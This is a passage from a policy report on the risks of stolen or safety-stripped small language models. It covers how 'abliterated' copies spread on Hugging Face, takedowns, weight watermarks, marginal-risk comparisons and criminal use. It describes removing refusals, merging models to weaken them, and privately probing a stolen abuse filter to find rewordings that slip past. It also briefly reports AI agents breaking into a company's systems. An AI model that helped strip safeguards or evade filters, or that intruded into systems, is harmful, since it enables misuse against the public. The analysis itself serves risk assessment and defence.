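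With a closed-weight model, unlike an open one, a developer could filter out sensitive knowledge and still make it available to trusted users. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping that knowledge in a separate database that the model can consult only for those users. A biologist with permission would still get a full answer, but someone who stole only the weights would have to find the missing information elsewhere.

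## How stripped copies spread and whether they can be recalled

People without the skill to remove a model's refusals can still use a copy that someone else has stripped. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosts thousands of stripped models that anyone can download. Nearly all of them began as open-weight models that people obtained lawfully. They are good evidence of how stripped models spread, but fewer sites would host a stolen one, because its owner could demand its removal.

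### Four ways to pass a model on

People share a stripped model whole, as a compressed copy, as part of a merge with other models, or as an adapter. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the files are roughly these sizes:

| Form | Size | Download at 100 megabits a second | What the recipient needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model, 16 bits per weight | 16 GB | about 21 minutes | a card with more than 16 GB of memory |
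| Compressed copy, 4 bits per weight | 4 GB | about 5 minutes | an 8 GB card |
| Merge, 16 bits per weight | 16 GB | about 21 minutes | a card with more than 16 GB of memory |
| Adapter | under 100 MB | under 8 seconds | the original model |

Sharing the whole file is practical because the model is small. A 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits takes up 140 gigabytes, needs more than three hours to download at the same speed, and won't fit on any consumer graphics card. Compression also lets people run small models on cheap cards and even some phones.

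A merge combines the weights of two or more models. In the simplest version, both models have the same architecture, and the new weights are a weighted average of the old ones:

θ = aθ₁ + (1 − a)θ₂, with a between 0 and 1.

Merging models takes no training or data, and with small models, an ordinary computer can do the arithmetic. The aim is often to combine a stripped model's low refusal rate with another model's skills, but merging can also weaken refusals further. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) tested 20 modified models, and the most compliant was a merge that refused less often than one of the stripped models that went into it.

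Adapters are the easiest to send, but they work only for someone who already has the original weights. That normally limits them to open-weight models, though models shipped to customers' devices may be an exception. Anyone whose browser has downloaded Gemini Nano already has its weights, so someone who trained an adapter for it could share that small file without passing on any of Google's files. The recipients would still need software that could run the adapter with the model, and Google's next update would probably make the adapter useless.

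### How many stripped models there are

The most detailed count is *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, a census that the security company 10a Labs published in September 2026. The company searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, some in Chinese or Japanese, that people use to advertise stripped models, and went through everything that 15 prolific producers had published. It found 17,727 repositories, the pages where users store a model's files. OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted them and rejected about 30% as irrelevant.

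That left 12,360 repositories published between January 2024 and early March 2026. They were 3,471 original stripped models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges and 178 datasets. Models with 3 to 8 billion parameters made up 41% of the entries, and 10a Labs notes that models of this size are the easiest to run on home graphics cards and laptops.

Nobody checked GPT-5's sorting against human judgement, so its error rate is unknown. The search would also have missed models whose names and descriptions don't indicate that their safeguards were removed, and any models outside Hugging Face. The figures are more reliable as a rough estimate than as an exact count.

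In the 22 months before November 2025, people published about 89 original stripped models a month. Then a free program automated most of the work, and the rate rose to about 338 a month over the next four and a half months.

10a Labs also searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found 1,643 software projects that use or recommend a stripped model. It classed a quarter of them as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. New projects rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. This growth began before the automated program appeared, at about the time a separate service made compressed models much easier to install. That service appears in the instructions of 43% of the projects, while only 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. Easy installation seems to have mattered more to these programmers than the number of models available.

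Other counts differ because they measure different things. Sokhansanj found 8,608 repositories on Hugging Face in September 2025, with 43.1 million downloads in total. But the search terms included "roleplay", a label that fits many fiction-writing models whether or not anyone has removed their safeguards. Downloads also overstate the number of users, since one person may download the same model many times. For comparison, one ordinary 7-billion-parameter model had 38.4 million downloads.

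NPR reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 "abliterated" models, up from about 600 in 2024 (Michigan Public, *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*). These are models whose weights somebody has edited to remove their ability to refuse. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports more than 6,500 in July, under several labels. Counts by label probably include many compressed copies, so they don't contradict the census's smaller number of originals.

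### Whether the copies really comply

A label doesn't prove that a model has lost its safeguards. Sokhansanj put 50 unsafe requests to the 20 modified models and to 5 unmodified ones. The modified models complied with 80.0% on average and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. The unmodified average would be about 14% without one poorly safeguarded model, which complied with 39% of the requests. GPT-5 graded the answers, and in a sample of 300 it agreed with Sokhansanj's own judgement about compliance 99.7% of the time.

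Larger models did not comply more often than smaller ones, and some with 14 billion parameters complied at least as often as others with 70 billion. This fits the TamperBench results, in which size made little difference to how harmful a model could become. But Sokhansanj favoured the largest recent model in each family, so the test provides little evidence about models small enough for a phone. The test also counted partial answers as compliance and didn't measure whether answers were correct.

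### What "persistence" means

10a Labs calls redistribution the "persistence layer" for stripped models because a model that other people have repackaged stays available after its producer's page disappears. On average, each original in the census has 2.4 compressed copies.

The number of copies per original varies widely. One producer's 192 originals account for about 1,800 of the copies, an average of more than nine each, while the other originals average fewer than two. Many originals may have no copies.

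The people who strip models and the people who repackage them are mostly different. The census identified at least 1,055 producers and 1,011 redistributors, and only 24% of the producers also repackaged models. Most producers published a single stripped model. Redistribution is far more concentrated, with three accounts responsible for 52% of the compressed copies. One of these takes public requests and has automated part of the work. Another has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, of which a small share are stripped.

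Taking a model off a site altogether means removing every copy. If a host has a 90% chance of finding and removing each one, independently of the others, its chance of removing an original and two copies is 0.9³, or about 73%. For an original and nine copies, the chance is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A host could do better by searching for a file's digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from its contents, but compressing or merging a model changes that code.

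Concentration also makes the copies easier to remove, since Hugging Face could delete about half of the compressed copies in the census by closing three accounts. One of those accounts, with 936 copies, has disappeared since 10a Labs collected its data. 10a Labs says that copies of the account's models persist elsewhere, but doesn't say how many or who removed the account. The evidence for persistence is therefore mainly a count of copies at one time, not a record of what happened to models after a takedown. If Hugging Face decided to ban every copy, those under different names on its site would be removed too, but copies on other sites and on people's own disks would remain.

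Some users are preparing for a ban. In December 2026, a post on PyTorchKR, a Korean forum for machine-learning developers, described a members-only archive that shares models directly between its users' computers. Members earn extra credit for keeping a model that nobody else in the archive holds. The public catalogue listed 33 items, including 23 stripped models, with a total size of about 936 gigabytes. Items average 28 gigabytes and fit easily on a home disk, so volunteers can maintain such an archive without a data centre. But every original was still on Hugging Face when the post appeared, and the archive's ability to keep a model available after a ban is untested.

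### What hosts forbid and what they have removed

Hugging Face's rules do not appear to forbid removing safety training as such. The part of its content policy reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* bans content designed to damage systems or gain unauthorised access to them, and content that attempts to generate malicious code, but doesn't mention missing safeguards. Hugging Face may therefore allow a general-purpose stripped model but not one that its maker advertises for cyberattacks.

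The company hasn't applied even that distinction consistently. According to Stokel-Walker, Hugging Face removed a stripped version of the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 in early October 2026, after the person who stripped it marketed it for "offensive cyber". Another stripped version by the same person stayed up, although users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Other people's models with similar marketing also stayed up. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it removed only one.

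Regulators have had some effect. In November 2025, eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, announced that Hugging Face had changed its terms after warnings that Australians were using models from the site to create child sexual abuse material. Before uploading a model, users must now take steps to reduce the risk that others will use it to produce such material or pro-terror material. The company must enforce the rule when it learns of a breach, and eSafety can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million if it doesn't. The rule covers only these two kinds of material, but a stripped model that readily produces either could breach it.

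Image models provide the clearest example of what happens after a ban. In May 2025 the model-sharing site Civitai, under pressure from payment processors, announced that it would ban models that imitate real people. It gave uploaders a short period before removing the files, which made it easier for users to organise and move them elsewhere. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that they were still there more than a week after 404 Media's report.

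Even a takedown that every host joined would do little about a stripped open-weight model, because the original would still be available and anyone could strip it again for less than a dollar. The developer of one program that strips models told NPR of plans to keep it available if hosts take down the models. Removal can still reduce casual use. Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip a model themselves, but that there was a gap between doing so and offering it to everybody. The GitHub figures support this, since programmers mostly chose models that were easy to install.

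### Whether a stolen model would spread the same way

The owner of a stolen model has a better legal position than a developer that gave its weights away, because a thief has no right to license the weights to others. Users who publish something on Hugging Face grant every other user a permanent, irrevocable licence to use and adapt it, according to ConductAtlas' *User Content License to Hugging Face*. Deleting the page later doesn't cancel that licence.

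The owner can send Hugging Face a takedown notice. Hugging Face then checks the notice, informs the uploader and disables the file, according to the procedure that ConductAtlas quotes. If the uploader objects, the owner has 14 US business days to take legal action, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. An anonymous thief would seldom want to start a legal dispute, so most notices would probably succeed. But the uploader might have a case if a court decided that copyright doesn't protect weights.

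Hugging Face sometimes acts quickly on a complaint. In *Legal issue(s)*, staff member julien-c announced that the company was disabling a repository as a precaution after a copyright complaint. That repository held a dataset, but disabling a model's repository would likewise stop people downloading stolen weights from that page. Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that the site's ordinary reporting button opens a public discussion, which could tell more people where to find a stolen model. An owner might therefore prefer to send a private notice.

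The busiest redistributors also have reasons to avoid stolen models. They depend on accounts with hundreds or thousands of files, and Hugging Face can suspend an account that breaks its rules. The free software they rely on may not support a closed model's architecture. So the census is probably a poor guide to how openly a stolen model would spread. If the stolen model were much better than the free ones, demand could overcome some of these obstacles.

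Past leaks give only partial guidance. LLaMA reached a file-sharing network within days, and users posted copies of Gemini Nano soon after extracting it. Meta, which had offered LLaMA only to approved researchers, sent takedown requests in March 2023, including one against a GitHub repository that helped people download the weights. After the Miqu leak, Mistral's chief executive merely suggested that the leaker credit the company. A determined owner could probably keep a stolen model off the main sites, making it harder for ordinary users to find, but couldn't remove private copies or stop users from exchanging them directly.

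### Watermarks in the weights

A developer that finds a suspicious copy has to prove where it came from, especially if somebody has renamed, compressed or retrained it. One way to do this is to hide a watermark in the weights before the theft. Brown and colleagues tested a watermark that records when and where a particular copy was in use, such as in which data centre.

In simplified form, the developer writes one bit of the message by secretly choosing R weights and assigning each of them a plus or a minus sign. It then shifts every chosen weight by a small amount γ in the direction of its sign. To read the bit, it multiplies each chosen weight by its sign and adds up the results. The shifts all add together, giving Rγ. The weights' ordinary values mostly cancel out, leaving random noise of about σ√R, where σ is the typical spread of the weights. The signal is therefore stronger than the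 noise by a factor of

Rγ ÷ (σ√R) = γ√R ÷ σ.

Brown and colleagues set γ at 6σ ÷ √R, which makes this factor 6. With 10,000 chosen weights, each shift is 6% of the typical spread, too small to affect the model much. They added spare bits to their 128-bit message so they could correct errors when reading it.

In one experiment, researchers put a watermark into one layer of a model and then retrained the model on 1.2 million tokens. Fewer than 3% of the bits changed, and error correction recovered the whole message. Since malicious fine-tuning can take only minutes, a watermark that survives moderate retraining would often survive the removal of refusals too. An adapter kept as a separate file threatens the watermark even less, because it leaves the original weights unchanged.

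The result is weaker evidence about a thief who compresses the model or tries to erase the mark. Brown and colleagues say they didn't test deliberate removal, and the watermark test they describe retrained the model without compressing it. In their main compression experiment, they reduced a model to about one bit per weight and restored it with a billion tokens of training, more than 800 times as much as in the watermark test. Ordinary quantisation should do less damage because its rounding errors would mostly cancel out in the sum, but that needs testing. Merging with an unmarked model would weaken the signal.

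The owner needs the suspect file to read this kind of watermark. If the thief runs the model on a private server and lets others send it requests, the owner can see only its answers. *THEMIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a watermark that can be detected from those answers. The model gives a particular wrong answer whenever an input contains a secret mark, such as a small square in the corner of a picture. An owner who sees that answer often enough can conclude that the model is a copy.

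Huang and colleagues designed THEMIS so that app stores could watermark models already inside phone apps. It worked on 327 of the 403 apps they tried. The models' accuracy fell by less than one percentage point when the researchers had plenty of suitable pictures, but by up to 13 points when they had to generate their own data. These models recognise images, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work on language models.

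The watermark survived when an attacker trained a new model on the marked model's answers. Huang and colleagues didn't test fine-tuning or pruning, which removes some of a model's weights, because they assumed the models' read-only format would prevent both. But THEMIS works by rebuilding such models in an editable form, and a skilled thief might do the same.

A watermark shows where a copy came from only if the developer marked each copy differently. Mistral's chief executive described the leaked copy of Miqu as watermarked. If each customer's copy had its own mark, Mistral could have traced the leak from the file alone, but a shared mark would have shown only that the model was Mistral's. Everyone who downloads the same version of Gemini Nano receives the same weights, so a watermark could identify the model but not the person who extracted it. Marking millions of copies separately would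 complicate updates, and a thief with two copies could compare them to find some of the marks.

Tracing a copy can help a developer win a takedown dispute, sue a company that uses the model, or find the security flaw through which it leaked. But tracing doesn't disable the copy, and if someone uses it privately, the developer has nothing to inspect.

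## What a stolen small model adds to the harm already possible

If a fraudster writes scam emails with a stolen model, and a free one would have written them just as well, the theft has added almost nothing to the fraud. The last premise of the argument therefore depends on a comparison. Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, measure the marginal risk of open models against existing technologies, closed models or some other reference point. For a stolen model, it is

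marginal risk = expected harm with the theft − expected harm without it.

Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for estimating such a difference. The analyst names the threat and the people behind it, describes the existing risk, describes the existing defences, looks for evidence that the model increases that risk, asks how easily defenders could respond, and states the assumptions. Six of the seven earlier misuse studies they examined left the analysis incomplete. They conclude that those studies don't by themselves show that open models have added to the risk, but they don't conclude that the studies were wrong.

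The added harm varies by crime. Email filters catch many phishing messages whether a person or a machine wrote them, so a model that writes more of them adds less harm than its output suggests. People had made fake sexual images with photo editors for years, but open image models let non-experts make them of a particular person, and Kapoor and colleagues found clear evidence of added harm.

The fairest comparison for a stolen small model is the best open-weight model that runs on the same hardware, with its safeguards removed if such a version exists. Keeping the hardware the same separates the effect of the theft from the effect of cheap computing. But a criminal may also be able to rent a bigger machine for a larger open model, trick a hosted closed model, or search the web, and each of these options can only reduce what the theft adds. The same-hardware comparison is therefore about right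 for a criminal who insists on working in private, but may overstate the added harm for everybody else.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, came closest to making this comparison in August 2025. It found that a top gaming card costing under $2,500 could run open-weight models that matched the most capable models of any kind from 6 to 12 months earlier. It considered models of up to 28 billion parameters for an older 24-gigabyte card and up to 40 billion for a newer 32-gigabyte one, all at 4 bits per weight. It drew one trend line through the best of these models' scores and another through the scores of the most capable models overall, and measured the average time between the lines.

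The gap was 6.3 months on a composite index, a little over 7 months on tests of general knowledge and graduate-level science, and 12.4 months on a site where people vote for the better of two answers. Epoch AI warned that small open models are more likely to be tuned for particular benchmarks, so the gap in real use may be somewhat longer.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its work up to late October 2026, contains no newer estimate for consumer cards, but its published scores allow a rough update. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one number. In Epoch AI's data from May 2026, a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, dated February 2026, scored 144.9. According to Epoch AI's record of the frontier, closed models first reached about that level with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at the end of March 2025. The gap is therefore 11 months, near the top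 of the 2025 range. One model is weak evidence, and its true score could plausibly be anywhere from 141 to 151. The score is also for the version that Alibaba hosts, which may perform better than a copy compressed to fit on a home card.

Larger open-weight models are closer to the frontier. Epoch AI estimated that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models of any size trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, or 8 points on the index. Its previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

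Open-weight models seem to lag further behind closed ones in hacking ability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks, including a 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, reports that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed like closed models released four to seven months before it. In 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the closed frontier. Barry used an index of several benchmarks and AISI used its own tests, so the higher figure doesn't show that the gap has widened again. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gave no lag in months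 in its overall verdict on GLM-5.2, but judged it "still significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models" at cyber tasks.

GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 are far too large for a home graphics card. The best small open models can't be better at hacking than the best open models of any size, so their lag behind the frontier must be at least as long.

### Whether public benchmarks understate the gap

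Developers can train a model towards the questions in a public benchmark, on purpose or by accident, so that its score overstates its general ability. Epoch AI points to evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers try harder to raise their public scores. It also notes that its index covers only models with enough public results, while the leading closed developers don't always release their best models. Both problems make the gap between open-weight and closed models look smaller than it is.

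The four-month figure is also generous to open models for a statistical reason. Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of them. When it required the open model to have the higher score outright, the gap rose to six months. A simple check points the same way. Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. At that rate, a gap of 8 points represents

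8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 7 months.

Six or seven months is therefore a better estimate of the overall gap than four, even before allowing for private benchmarks. AISI didn't optimise its set-up for the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them, which would mean its results slightly overstate the gap.

### The missing comparison between small models

These figures compare open models with the best closed models, which are probably much too large to run at home. Somebody who steals a small closed model gets something well below the frontier. The question is how far that model is ahead of an open one of the same size, and closed developers seldom publish sizes. OpenAI's "mini" and "nano" models are the nearest available examples. These are the scores in Epoch AI's May 2026 data:

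| Model | Weights | Size | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | open | about 1 trillion parameters | January 2026 | 148.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | open | 35 billion | February 2026 | 144.9 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | closed | unpublished | March 2026 | 146.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | closed | unpublished | March 2026 | 148.7 |

GPT-5.4 nano was 1.3 points ahead of the Qwen model, which is a little over a month of progress at the frontier's rate. GPT-5.4 mini was 3.9 points ahead, or just over three months. The uncertainty in each score is larger than either difference, and both closed models may be too large for a consumer card. Still, nothing in the table suggests that small closed models are far ahead of small open ones. The choice of hardware also matters, because a criminal willing to rent a large machine could have had Kimi K2.5, which scored about the same as GPT-5.4 mini, seven weeks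 before OpenAI released mini.

### A stolen model with a free equal

Stealing a small model adds almost nothing to misuse if an open-weight model of the same size can do the same things. This is probably true of Apple's on-device model, which graders rated about level with free alternatives in English. It may also be true of Gemini Nano, because its newer versions closely follow Gemma.

A free model is often a better choice for a criminal than a stolen one, because other people have already removed the free model's safeguards and written software for it. The stolen model's owner can still suffer a serious commercial loss, which is a good reason to protect the weights but isn't evidence that the public is in more danger.

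### A closed model some months ahead

A small closed model that is better than its open rivals gives a thief an advantage until they catch up. If L is the number of months after the closed model's release that an open equal appears, and d is the number of months after release that the thief gets a working copy, the advantage lasts

L − d months.

Suppose an equally capable open model appears six months after a model's release, and a thief needs one month to get a stolen copy working. A thief who copies the model two months after its release has an advantage for three months. Copying it two months before release extends the advantage to seven months, because the stolen copy then works a month before the release (d = −1). Security therefore matters most while a model is new or still unreleased. Stealing an old model that its developer has stopped improving may give a thief no advantage.

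How much those months matter depends on the crime. A slightly better model adds little to scam emails, since older models already write fluent ones. In hacking, a model that finds flaws others miss lets an attacker use them before the software's makers know they exist. An attack that succeeds in those months may do damage that lasts for years. The lag on the harmful task itself is therefore a better guide to the added harm than the lag on a general index.

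### A specialist trained on sensitive data

A small specialist model can have no free equivalent, because its value comes from data that nobody else has. A drug company might train one on unpublished experiments with viruses, or a security firm might train one on private reports of software flaws. A thief would get the model's skill without having to collect the data. As explained earlier, adding dangerous knowledge to a model costs far more than removing its refusals, and here the model's owner has already paid to add the knowledge.

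OpenAI's 2025 tests of gpt-oss are the best available evidence on how much an attacker could gain by building such a specialist from a free model. Wallace and colleagues compared the versions they had trained for biology and hacking with three other open-weight models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's o3. Their stated aim was to measure marginal risk, meaning what releasing gpt-oss would add to what people could already download.

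In biology, the version of gpt-oss trained to use a web browser was generally the strongest open-weight model. On tests run with the biosecurity group SecureBio, it averaged about 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. But another open model already scored at or near the level of the ordinary gpt-oss without browsing on most tests. The competing models had not received the same additional training, so their true limits were probably higher and the real difference smaller than the measured one.

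Training on 264 practice challenges barely improved the model's hacking. It did slightly better on professional-level challenges, but the gain was within the margin of error. In five simulated networks, every model, including o3, failed completely without hints from the researchers. The models mostly managed their time badly or abandoned promising approaches, and more hacking practice did little to fix this.

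Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss added a small amount of risk in biology and did not significantly advance the frontier. If a well-funded team can't easily turn a free model into an expert, a specialist model that somebody has already built is worth more to a thief, but the result also suggests that such models were rare in 2025. Open models have become much better at hacking since then, so the cyber result is out of date. None of the gpt-oss results come from a model small enough to run on a home graphics card.

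A stolen specialist model adds to the risk only if it outperforms the specialist models that are freely available. In August 2026 The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that Cisco had released Antares, a set of open-weight models that search code for vulnerabilities. A stolen model for the same task would have to find vulnerabilities that Antares and the best general models miss. Training on private reports of unfixed vulnerabilities could give it that ability, and the model may also have memorised parts of those reports.

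The case that a stolen model adds harm is stronger for hazardous biology, because some developers deliberately leave the relevant data out of their open models. Even so, a lack of information may not be what stops an attacker. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding information for a biological attack. Those models were much weaker than today's, but an attacker with a stronger model would still need materials and a laboratory.

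### A filter that detects abuse

Developers also use small models to screen the requests that people send to large ones. Such a filter may be unable to write anything dangerous, so comparing it with other small models does not measure the harm its theft could cause. That harm comes from the large model it protects, which may be among the most capable in the world.

Somebody who wants to get past a filter normally has to experiment on the developer's servers, and each blocked request may draw attention to the account. With a stolen copy, they can experiment in private. Suppose that 1 rewording in 100 gets through, and that the developer closes an account after 20 blocked requests. The chance of success before the account closes is

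1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%.

With 500 private attempts, the chance of finding a rewording that gets past the copy is about 99%. These numbers are invented, and real attempts aren't independent, but the example shows how a file of a few hundred megabytes could matter more than a general model fifty times its size.

The damage is limited because the large model may refuse the request anyway, or a second filter may catch the answer. Most importantly, the filter still runs on the developer's machines, so the developer can replace it after discovering the theft, and the stolen copy becomes a poor guide to the new one. A stolen general model, by contrast, keeps its abilities for as long as somebody has the file.

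The theft also matters only if the filter was hard to bypass. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an analysis from Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Nobody would need to steal a filter to get past defences as weak as GLM-5.3's. Anthropic sells a competing model and so has an interest in the comparison, but AISI, a government body, also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of other open models.

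### Why better small models strengthen both sides of the comparison

Models of a given file size become more capable each year, so both a thief who takes 4 gigabytes and anyone who lawfully downloads 4 gigabytes get a better model than before. The marginal risk of theft depends on the gap in capability between the stolen model and the downloadable one, which can stay the same or shrink while both improve. Epoch AI found that in 2025, open models for consumer graphics cards were gaining 125 rating points a year on a site where people vote for the better answer, while frontier models were gaining 80.

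The gap between small closed models and small open ones can become more dangerous even if it stays constant. Suppose a model needs a score of 150 to carry out a certain kind of attack unaided. If a small closed model reaches that score in January and a small open one in July, theft matters for that attack only during those six months, because neither model can do it before January and anyone can get an open model that can after July. Every dangerous ability has its own such period. As small models improve, these periods don't get longer, but they involve more serious abilities. Wallace and colleagues expect that, if progress continues, even small open models may reach the level that OpenAI classes as "High", where a model could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm.

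### Which models criminals use now

The best evidence on actual misuse concerns models that people downloaded for free. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) searched directories of AI tools for services that advertised uncensored text. They identified the underlying models in 65 of these services, and 52 used at least one open model without working safeguards. The most common business was sexual role-play, offered by 37 services, while ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. One role-play service had more than 14,000 active users and sold subscriptions from about $20 a month.

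Many of the models were small. The most popular, used by 18 of the services, had 13 billion parameters. The second most popular, used by ten, had 70 billion and would not fit on a consumer graphics card. Lin and colleagues' definition is broader than this report's because it includes models that never had safety training as well as those that lost it.

They also searched three underground forums and found 32 relevant listings. Twenty advertised services built on such models, and in the others, experienced users explained how to build cheap alternatives to criminal chatbots. Some sellers claimed to use GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters that had been on Hugging Face since March 2022.

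Lin and colleagues don't describe any of these models as stolen. The closest thing they report is breach of licence, as 25 of the 52 services used models commercially when the terms forbade it. Their study can't show what share of AI-assisted crime depends on stripped models, because they looked specifically for services of this type. Someone using a stolen model privately would not appear in a directory.

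The popular 13-billion-parameter model derives from Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023. It was still the most common choice in data that Lin and colleagues updated in July 2025, although much better models of that size were available by then. For erotic role-play, at least, a stolen model's lead of several months over open models seems to matter very little, because sellers weren't using the better models they could already get for free.

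Hacking may be different, since success there depends more on ability. Researchers at the company Dream found that somebody had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026). In October, according to Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per release across six releases. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues had found that open models added little risk in hacking, and they knew of no criminals using them to find flaws automatically. That judgement no longer holds for the largest open models, though the evidence still doesn't involve small models or stolen ones.

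Terrorism is harder to assess because a model's help may build up over weeks of conversation rather than come from a single secret. The model could correct a would-be attacker's mistakes, improve a plan and encourage somebody who might otherwise have given up. Comparing individual answers with web search results would miss much of this. A stripped model on a private computer is also cheap, easy to use and hard to monitor, whether it was stolen or freely available. The argument therefore supports concern about stripped models in general more than concern about theft.

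### Why theft may add little

On the evidence so far, a criminal who wants a small model without safeguards can already get one, with instructions and technical support from other users, and can rent a machine to run a larger open model if they need a more capable one. Stealing a closed model takes effort and risks prosecution, and the thief gets a model that free software may not be able to run and that free models will probably match within months.

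Open models also help defenders. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions more. If useful and dangerous abilities become freely available at the same time, a company may do more for the public by finding and fixing software flaws than by guarding a small model as if it were a weapon.

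This argument is strong for ordinary small models and for crimes such as fraud, but it assumes that other developers release equivalent models for free. If open-weight developers began to filter their data thoroughly, or governments restricted what these developers could publish, a future closed model might never have a free equivalent.

### Why the choice not to release is worth protecting

The opposing view starts from the objection that a developer can always call marginal risk small if each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last. Twenty-four releases that each raised some dangerous ability by 3% would together double it. Wallace and colleagues warn about this problem and advise developers to consider absolute risk too. On this view, the free availability of a slightly weaker model neither makes a stolen one harmless nor justifies letting the next one get out.

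Theft also permanently takes away the developer's control over who has the model. A company that keeps its weights private can still publish them later, restrict access to people it trusts, or delete them. Once a copy without safeguards is circulating, the company can no longer do any of these effectively.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, only to selected defenders. Fasano and colleagues report that the model helped find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. By late September GLM-5.3 offered similar abilities to anyone who could run it. If somebody had stolen Mythos Preview in April and passed it on, defenders would have lost a head start of about five months. Papadatos, a critic of open releases quoted in The Next Web, argues that attackers also use such time better, because a ransomware gang can change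 its methods in a week, while a hospital needs longer.

A few thefts could account for nearly all the added risk, so the average risk per theft is misleading. Most small closed models may have freely available equivalents, but a developer that withholds a model because it is dangerous has usually done so because no equivalent is available. Thieves looking for something valuable will be drawn to the same model.

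Mythos Preview is only an analogy for a small model, however. Nobody has shown that it would run on a home graphics card, and the evidence discussed here includes no small language model that a developer withheld for safety reasons. The case also shows that protecting weights has limits, since another company's release ended the head start even though Anthropic kept its model secure.

### What would settle the disagreement

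A direct comparison of small closed and open models would be the most useful evidence. An evaluator such as AISI could test closed models whose developers disclosed their sizes, in confidence if necessary, against open models with their safeguards removed, using the same graphics card. The tests should measure harmful tasks rather than general knowledge. A lead of a few weeks for the closed models would support the view that theft adds little, while a lead of a year in hacking or biology would be strong evidence against it.

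Researchers could also track how quickly criminals switch when a better free model appears. If they switch within days, they are limited by the ability of their current models, and a stolen model that outperforms the free ones would be worth having. It would not be worth having if they keep using models from 2023. Researchers could find out by repeating Lin and colleagues' method every few months, particularly on services that sell hacking tools.

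The value of a head start depends on how much defenders repair before it ends. Defenders who find 10,000 vulnerabilities still have to fix them, and the Firefox result shows that even a published fix can help attackers until it reaches users. Five months might be enough to protect a browser that updates itself, but not hospital equipment that nobody has updated in years.

Finally, the added harm depends on how many small models have abilities that no open model shares. A company whose general assistant summarises messages could fairly easily show that freely available models are just as capable, but the owner of a specialised biology model or an abuse filter could not, and may be the only one who knows the model exists.

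## Security and legal duties for small models

If a small model has no free equivalent, its owner has to decide how much to spend on guarding it. The most detailed public guidance is *Securing AI Model Weights*, for which RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts in AI, information security and national security. RAND wrote it for frontier models, the most capable of their time, and only some of the advice makes sense for a model of a few gigabytes. The laws that mention weight security also focus on the largest models.

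### RAND's five security levels

RAND lists 38 ways to obtain a model's weights, in nine groups. An attacker might run unauthorised code, misuse a login, break the access controls, or avoid them by finding a less secure copy. The other groups are attacks specific to AI, eavesdropping and similar technical methods, physical break-ins, compromised suppliers, and bribery or blackmail of insiders. RAND counts distillation among the AI-specific attacks.

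The experts scored how feasible each of the 38 attacks was for five classes of attacker. Eight were probably infeasible for amateurs, criminals and insiders but feasible for states, so a developer worried only about the weaker attackers can ignore those eight. RAND then described a security level to match each class of attacker.

| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Examples of what it adds |
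|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | multi-factor login, regular software updates |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | weights only on servers, monitoring of copies |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | fewer people with access, two independent layers of defence |
| 4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | encryption while the model runs, four independent layers |
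| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

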